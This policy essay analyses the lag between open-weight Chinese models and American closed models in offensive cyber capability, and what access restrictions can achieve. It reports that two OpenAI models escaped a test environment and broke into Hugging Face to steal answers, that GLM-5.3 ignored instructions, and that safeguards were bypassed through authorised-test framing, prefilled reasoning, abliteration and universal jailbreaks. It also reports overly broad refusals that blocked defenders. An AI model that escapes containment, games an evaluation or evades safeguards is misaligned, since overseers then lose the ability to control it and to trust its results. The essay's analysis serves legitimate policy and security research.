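CAISI uses a statistical method called item response theory to combine results from many tests. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. This lets CAISI compare models that didn't all take the same tests. On its scale, a model that is *d* points stronger than another has 10^(d/400) times the odds of solving a given task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 percent.

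| Open-weight model | Evaluator and tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, several fields | – | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
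| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

CAISI and AISI agree about GLM-5.2's cyber skills. CAISI's longer estimates of the lag are broader than AISI's because they cover mathematics, science and software engineering as well as cyber tasks.

The measured lag also depends on which tests are used within a field. On one set of school competition problems in mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5 percent, so the test was too easy to show a lag. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. PortBench's answers aren't public, so a developer can't train its model on them, even by accident. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly below Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test,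 although Zhipu had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

In April, a White House memorandum claimed that models distilled from American ones only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, objected that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills. CAISI's results for the next version, GLM-5.2, partly support both the memorandum and Lebovic. The model's coding was weaker than Zhipu's claims suggested, but its cyber skills held up in tests by two governments.

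David Sacks gave a less formal estimate in June, saying the United States was six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That lead is close to CAISI's overall estimates and longer than either institute's estimate for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks.

### Kimi K3 finishes the simulated attack

AISI had promised to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 next, and did so with CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot published its weights.

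On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April, though that model finished the attack in three of ten attempts.

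In those April tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Kimi K3 falls between the two. It came out about five months after Opus 4.6 and three months after Mythos Preview, so its lag on this network was probably between three and five months, shorter than GLM-5.2's.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and asks it to turn each into the most powerful attack it can. Models get partial credit for intermediate steps such as reading memory that should be off limits. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved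 it, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

Moonshot has since published the weights, but few people can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware. TechInformed gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, more than four times the memory of a server with eight H100 chips. A criminal group could rent several servers or compress the weights, but it couldn't run the model on an ordinary office computer.

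### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 came without meaningful safeguards.

In the main comparison, on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is small enough to be chance. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program four times, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

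Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for new flaws. In one session, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit after eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

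The second test may matter more for ordinary users. An attacker who starts from published flaws doesn't have to find new ones, and can still attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. But professional security researchers guided the model in both experiments, and 20 minutes of their guidance helps more than 20 minutes of a beginner's.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells closed models that compete with much cheaper open-weight ones, and the danger of GLM-5.3 helps to justify Anthropic's restrictions. Its comparison also uses Mythos Preview from April instead of Mythos 5 from June. That is a fair way to measure a lag, but a casual reader might think GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's best model. Zhipu's own figures, in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show that it had not. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on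 ExploitBench, compared with 78 percent for Mythos 5. On the six-hour ExploitGym test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

Zhipu's 54.4 percent is much higher than Anthropic's 12 percent, probably because Zhipu's score includes the partial credit and Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2 percent with partial credit, so Zhipu's figure also puts GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. Zhipu also has a reason to exaggerate its model's abilities, but CAISI, which doesn't sell a competing model, estimated a lag of about four months on its combined cyber tests on 17 September. Anthropic's central claim therefore seems sound. At least for writing exploits, an open-weight model repeated the April jump about four months later, which AISI could not predict in July.

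CAISI's estimate compares GLM-5.3 with the best American models, including those that only vetted customers can use, so it measures how far the public trails approved customers.

Whole attacks are harder for GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it finished three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* notes that GPT-6 Astra had finished nine of ten attacks and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all twelve, though the tests were not identical.

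Those two models are newer than GLM-5.3, so the comparison shows the size of the gap but not the lag in time. Irregular's earlier results give a rough idea of the lag. In its tests, closed models began making this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The first open-weight model to finish a scenario was Kimi K3, released in July 2026. If those two milestones are comparable, the lag was about seven months, similar to AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 on long attacks.

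Irregular also found that models can rely on memorized code in many of these tests. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it memorized, but this would not help it find a flaw that has been in the code for years. Irregular has seen closed models draw on memory too, so this may inflate both sides' scores without changing the lag much.

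### DeepSeek against a restricted OpenAI model

In November, Wired reported on an experiment by Vals, an AI model evaluation company, that suggests an even smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes two simulated attacks. In one, the models had to break into a company's network through its public website. In the harder one, they had to break into one company to reach another's network.

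In two tests of network hacking, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model for approved partners, met about 81 percent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 percent. In the harder test, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives (87 percent) and DeepSeek met 21 (68 percent). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* says that the overall figures are averages of the two tests. If so, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier test, with about 78 percent to OpenAI's 75. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

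Nikil Ravi, a researcher at Vals, concluded that open-weight models are starting to catch up with the best models in trusted-access programmes. The results support this more strongly for simple attacks than for the harder one. Two simulated networks are a very small sample, and one lucky or unlucky step early in an attack can affect many later objectives. OpenAI announced a newer restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, so GPT-6 Sol Daybreak was no longer its best model for this work when Wired's report appeared.

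The Vals results can't be converted into a lag in months, because Vals compared DeepSeek with a current model, not a series of older ones. But they fit the pattern in AISI's tests, where the open-weight models did relatively well on short tasks and fell behind on long ones.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A comparison of raw ability overstates how useful the closed models are to an attacker. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, when it measured their abilities, but an attacker with an ordinary account has to use the models with those safeguards on.

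The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both useful and dangerous applications, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. For someone who can't get approval or find a jailbreak, a slightly weaker open-weight model may therefore already be the best available tool for writing exploits.

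CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were a little better. The model refused most of 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. GLM-5.2 seems to detect malicious intent when the user states it, but few criminals would need to state it.

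GLM-5.3 had the same weakness. It refused direct malicious requests from Anthropic's researchers, but complied 64 percent of the time when they described the work as an authorised security test, and 92 percent of the time when they also wrote the beginning of its reasoning. The researchers then altered the weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. The altered model complied every time and kept broadly similar scientific ability. Other developers had published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to do this.

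In tests by the non-profit Far.ai, hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked against two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. Developers of closed models can repair the safeguards for every customer at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's discovery in June, but Zhipu can't repair the safeguards in copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

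None of these tests measures how often criminals use open-weight models. Anthropic could describe the Chinese laboratories' requests in detail because the requests passed through its servers, but Zhipu has no such records of what people do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. Investigators may find a model's traces on a seized computer or in malware it wrote, but they will probably miss many cases, so a lack of known attacks would be only weak evidence that open-weight models are harmless.

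### What open models offer defenders

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders that a vetted account can't provide. AISI lists several, such as being able to run the model privately, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change or disappear. The small testing firm in Lisbon could analyse a client's network with GLM-5.3 on its own server, without an American company keeping the client's passwords for 30 days. The firm also wouldn't lose the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June.

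A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a US company that hosts a huge library of open-weight models, gave its chief executive, Clem Delangue, a strong argument for such models. Two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Tech Brew reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out the irony that American models attacked an American company and a Chinese one helped to defend it.

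The episode shows that badly aimed safeguards can fail a defender when help is most urgent. Open weights may not have been the only solution, since a closed model with relaxed safeguards would have done the same work. But Hugging Face would have needed approval to use it before the attack, because even a two-day wait is long during a break-in.

Some defenders prefer open-weight models for routine work as well. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Zhipu's models to win a three-month contest in finding flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong reason to choose these models. Zhipu has also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The ledger is useful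 only if someone repairs the flaws, and the volunteers who maintain such projects were already struggling with Anthropic's reports.

A defender also needs a model that follows instructions and resists commands that attackers hide in the emails or suspicious files it reads. None of the publicly known attacks of this kind that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, and it resisted new ones better than other open-weight models, though not as well as the American models. GLM-5.3's tendency to ignore Irregular's instructions is more worrying. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

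Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue is right that one browser patch protects everyone who installs it, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that its supplier rarely updates. Papadatos has the better argument for such a hospital, because GLM-5.3-Flash took only eight hours to combine two published flaws into an exploit.

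## Chinese developers and Beijing begin to restrict their own models

Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The effect of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customer checks therefore depends partly on decisions made in China. From August 2026, several of these companies began to limit what they released, and in October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI.

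### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners tried it in controlled settings. Zhipu published the weights before the end of August, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson, so the delay lasted 17 days at most.

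*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available by subscription, from $18 a month, before the weights came out, so paying customers apparently didn't have to wait. But *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a release limited to trusted partners, though this may refer only to the security tests. Either way, Zhipu could still cut off a user during those two weeks.

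Zhipu used the time to carry out security reviews and warn organisations about flaws in their systems. At the announcement, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws in its ledger and was still notifying the affected projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The two-week delay probably didn't protect many of these projects, because the usual repair period is 90 days. Attackers would have to find the undisclosed flaws themselves, but they could use the model that had helped find them.

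The delay also seems not to have applied to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights Zhipu published while the full model's weights were still pending. Anthropic later used GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit for about $20.

Any hardening Zhipu did to the full model had little lasting effect, because altered copies soon appeared. Zhipu had acknowledged that it couldn't prevent this. The model's licence contains a customer check that could affect a large cloud company but not a criminal group. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that sells access to the model, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass Zhipu's security review before using it commercially.

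Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". But the company had used practice tasks to train the model to find flaws, and it seems to have been surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them. Other Chinese developers tried leaving such material out.

### Training without attack material

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. NIST reported that the safeguards on its predecessor, Kimi K3, didn't stop that model from attempting attacks in the British and American government tests. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit the model's underlying ability to carry out attacks.

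The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber material from two stages of training, mid-training and reinforcement learning, but kept the general coding material in both. In mid-training, a model that has already learned from general text is trained on more carefully selected material. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

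To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without the filter. Its internal test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and two widely used JavaScript programs. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
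| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3 and the filtered one gained 47.7, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. The filter looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified these results.

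Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Moonshot said better coding data in general had also improved the model's cyber skills. He concludes that filtering slows the growth of these skills but doesn't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. Moonshot's figures support this conclusion, though they come from a single comparison.

The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the published model scored higher than any other open-weight model on the company's cyber benchmarks and, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, refused no questions on safety grounds. Moonshot's test had put DeepSeek's model ahead, so the ranking depends on the test. Artificial Analysis tested only the published version, so its results don't show how much the filter removed.

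Colville adds that Mythos 5 beat the filtered model by only 3 percentage points on "a key cybersecurity benchmark". He doesn't name the benchmark, and it may not be xdev-bench-hard, since kv.by gives no Mythos 5 score for that test. The comparison seems to come from Moonshot, which used it to argue that the company hadn't advanced the frontier.

A 3-point difference is hard to judge without the benchmark's name. In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which measures finding and confirming flaws (84.5 percent to 83.8 percent), but well below it on ExploitBench, which measures exploit writing. Kimi K3.1 Pro could likewise be close to Mythos 5 at one skill and far behind at the other.

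Moonshot made a very good general model despite the filter. Artificial Analysis' index of general ability put it first among open-weight models and three points behind the best closed one. It also ranked above GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. But anyone with enough computing power can train the published model on the material the filter removed. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would be expensive, so the filter should hinder a small gang more than a state.

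Tencent released its open-weight Hy4 on the same day that Moonshot released its weights. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data and kept only "defensive" cyber material. The report gives no scores with and without the filter, so Tencent's claim is harder to assess than Moonshot's. The filter may also make the model less useful to defenders, because analysts use reverse engineering to work out what malware does.

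Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, so it keeps control over access. Ding and Anderson present this decision alongside the other companies' cyber precautions, but they don't quote an explanation from Alibaba or give any measurement of the model's cyber skills.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Indian Express, KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describe the main AI provisions.

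| What a Chinese company might do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Export AI technology that generates or mutates malware | Ban |
| Export core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Ban |
| Export AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure | Ban |
| Export AI tools that help find software flaws | Restriction |
| Export the weights or private source code of a very large or "world-leading" model | Licence |
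| Run such a model on servers abroad | Counts as an export; an automatic licence is possible if the company owns the servers |
| Let foreigners use such a model through an app, a website or an online service | No control |
| Share technology that is already public | No control |

A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions. Two of these are training with at least 10^26 operations and having at least 2 trillion parameters. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

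The third condition is "global leading" capability, which means ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the second condition, and probably the third, because it ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion parameters, so it would need a licence only if it ranked high enough. The Straits Times ties the licence rule to training on "important data", but ChinaTalk, which examined the draft closely, treats any one of the three conditions as sufficient.

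It is less clear whether publishing new weights counts as an export. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development. These would hardly be necessary if publication weren't an export. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. If so, the government would learn about a release beforehand, but an automatic licence would let the developer go ahead after registering. Once the weights were public, the exemption for public technology would apply. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

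Only the duty to register exports took effect at once, on 16 October. It did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later. The bans and licence requirements were open for comment for a month, and Ding and Anderson still described them as a draft in mid-November. China's economic planning agency also said in November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

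### Safety, control and revenue

The Commerce Ministry cites safety, warning that non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Some evidence supports this concern. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biology abilities, would become strong enough to do harm.

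Ding and Anderson link the developers' restraint to the proposed ban, but the draft can't explain all of it. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared. Moonshot launched its filtered model only a week after, and could hardly have retrained a model of that size in that time. Moonshot may have known the draft was coming or acted for its own reasons.

The government also seems to want control over valuable technology. The draft covers the design of AI and memory chips, which has little to do with hacking. Registration also applies when a foreign company takes over a Chinese technology owner. Beijing had already forced Meta to reverse its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk thinks the new rule would give Beijing a clearer way to review similar deals. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the region, says Beijing increasingly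 regards its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

Developers may also withhold weights to earn more revenue. Moonshot lets people download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but a company that sells access to it and has over $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement. Alibaba can charge every user of a closed Qwen, and the draft wouldn't restrict those sales abroad. That motive explains Moonshot's and Tencent's filters less well, because customers who want a model for security testing may choose a competitor's instead.

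Beijing is unlikely to want all Chinese models closed. At the World Internet Conference in early November, premier Li Qiang praised open source as a way to share the benefits of AI, and ministers from 20 countries agreed to cooperate more closely on it. Open models have also won users and trust abroad for Chinese companies.

### When one developer publishes anyway

Attackers can choose the most capable model anyone has published, so one developer can undo the restraint of all the others by releasing a capable model. In Moonshot's own test, the filter lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score to a few points below that of DeepSeek's open-weight model. If the scores are right, an attacker who needs this skill can download the DeepSeek model instead.

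Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so if a competitor publishes a stronger model, Moonshot can publish one just as strong and still meet its aim. It already plans to increase its open models' cyber abilities gradually, according to kv.by.

A DeepSeek researcher said at the November conference that his laboratory was considering limits on some capabilities. If DeepSeek adopted them, Moonshot's filter would matter more, because attackers would have fewer good alternatives. But DeepSeek would face the same commercial problem as Moonshot if another company kept publishing unfiltered models.

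A government rule could solve this problem within China by binding every developer. The October draft would do so only if officials applied the ban on malware technology to general models that can write exploits, or made licences for open-source releases depend on a safety test. Automatic licences would leave the decision with each developer. Chinese rules also wouldn't bind companies elsewhere that publish weights, and they couldn't recall copies of GLM-5.3 that have already been downloaded. The model's Hugging Face page has shown about 410,000 downloads in one month.

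## How much a restriction can withhold when a weaker substitute is months away

A company that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses as a customer can wait for approval or download the best open-weight model. However strict the checks are, they can't keep the company further behind the frontier than that model is.

### The smaller of two delays

Let D be the access delay, the number of months the company waits after a model first reaches anyone outside its developer. Let L be the open-weight lag. On any given day, the company can choose between the best closed model of D months ago and an open-weight model about as good as the best closed model of L months ago. It will choose the better one, so:

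disadvantage in months = the smaller of D and L

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score has lately risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. If L is 4 months and D is 6, the company is 5 points behind, not 7.5. For the last two months of the wait, the customer already has something just as good, so the developer loses sales without withholding anything.

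| Restriction | D | Points behind if L is 4 months | Points behind if L is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's wait for GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 | About 3 months | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| The example above | 6 months | 5 | 7.5 |
| Permanent refusal, as for Chinese-owned companies | No end | 5 | 8.75 |

These figures are rough, because Epoch's index covers general ability and new models arrive in steps. They still show that the argument applies to a permanent refusal, which withholds no more than a wait of L months would, but not to a two-week wait, which open-weight models are too slow to shorten.

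Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is an extreme case. When Zhipu announced the model in August, it promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. It also planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. Once the weights were published, a user could download the model and remove its safeguards, even if Zhipu kept refusing that user on its own service.

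Closed models can also substitute for a restricted one. UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that only Mythos Preview could finish in April. A company without access to Mythos could pay to use one of those four, although the model's safeguards might block the work.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

For approved customers, the lag is a deadline. AISI calls it "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A defender has to get approved, search its software for flaws and repair them before then:

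approval + search + repair < L

If approval takes half a month, the search one month and the repairs three months, the defender needs 4.5 months in total. AISI's July estimate of the lag, L, was four to seven months. If L is seven months, the defender finishes with two and a half months to spare, but if L is four, it finishes half a month late. All three durations are assumptions. The time for approval matches Anthropic's two-week target for deciding on Red Team Access, and the time for repairs is about what researchers usually give a maintainer before they publish a flaw.

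If the developer approved its customers before launch, the total would fall to four months, which still leaves no margin with the shorter lag. Doubling the speed of the search would save only another two weeks, while doubling the speed of repairs would save six weeks. Better models mostly speed up the search, so extra engineers for the overworked maintainers may help defenders more than a somewhat better model would.

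The sum also leaves out the time users take to install the repair. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that models like Mythos would shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and so lead to more attacks on known but unpatched flaws. A patch can increase the risk for users who are slow to install it, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was.

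Some owners are very slow to patch. Gallagher, a device-security industry commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, worries most about old networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners often don't know what they have and seldom patch it. If patching takes two years, it hardly matters whether L is four months or seven. These owners need a different protection, such as taking the devices off the internet.

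A defender that misses the deadline by two weeks still benefits from the repairs it has already made. If it fixed the most dangerous flaws first, it could have removed most of the risk by the deadline.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 4.2 months later, and published the weights by the end of that month, at most 4.8 months after Anthropic's announcement. This interval applies to writing exploits, where the two models did about equally well in Anthropic's tests, but not to long attacks on networks, where GLM-5.3 is weaker.

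Fasano and colleagues, who ran those tests for Anthropic, describe Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders that lasted until models like GLM-5.3 arrived. How much of a head start it was depends on when a defender got in:

- Glasswing's launch partners had no wait for approval. With a month of searching and three months of repairs, they would have finished on 7 August, a week before Zhipu's announcement.
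- A defender that spent half a month on approval would have finished around 22 August, after the announcement but probably before the weights came out.
- The roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June would have finished on 2 October, at least a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3.
- Companies that applied to Anthropic's expanded programme in October had no head start over users of GLM-5.3, though they could get a newer version of Mythos.

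Actual repairs were slower than this, at least in open-source software. In November, almost nine in ten of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers still had no known fix.

Anthropic could have helped the June group by admitting it in April. But a larger group would have increased the risk of a leak, and outsiders had gained access to the preview on the first day even with the smaller group. Waiting two more months out of caution used up nearly half the time before an open-weight model caught up.

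### Adaptation buffers

Some researchers had expected restrictions to provide only a limited delay, and had asked how best to use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues observed that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also hinders useful applications. They urged governments and companies to work on adaptation as well, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

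Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, added a timetable to this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She agrees that AI could help people carry out very destructive attacks, and that some people will try. But she thinks an indefinite ban would be ineffective and would become more invasive the longer it lasted.

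Her reason is that policy can aim at two targets. One is the frontier, the best model at any time, which takes more computing power to build every year. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill for a novice to hack a power grid. The first developer to reach that level may need a world-class computing cluster, but the computing power required then falls quickly, and a couple of years later a gaming computer may be enough. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large piece of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

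The distinction also changes what L means. A company that competes with Anthropic cares about the frontier, and if it always stays four months behind, it may keep losing customers for years. A criminal who wants to break into one hospital needs a fixed level of skill. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, restrictions on newer models no longer affect this criminal, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

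Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before an ability spreads. Her examples of how to use it include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the coming attacks, building the best models into widely used defence software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this work doesn't need AI. She says she isn't a security expert and offers these as illustrations.

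Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability, and Toner supports limited delays for this purpose. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. If a reliable warning came two months before a model's release, defenders would have L + 2 months. With a four-month lag, they would have six months, enough for the 4.5-month plan above if they could use the extra time. They can't search with a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can complete the approval process, list the software they depend on and hire people to do the repairs.

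Toner doesn't claim this will be enough. AI may advance so fast that several threats arrive together, and critical infrastructure may be too hard to change in time. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes a published model a much better hacker. That would be a particular problem if people had already downloaded the model, because defenders would then have no buffer for the new skill.

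### The case against restricting access

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, see the short lag as a reason to rely much less on restrictions. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is mainly about what governments may forbid, but much of it also applies to developers' own restrictions. They say publicly available abilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months, not years". If a restriction can gain only that much time, they argue, the urgent task is to make schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses harder to attack.

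They also expect restrictions to escalate, because if another model undercut a government's limits on the first, the government would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access to capable closed models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They recall the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

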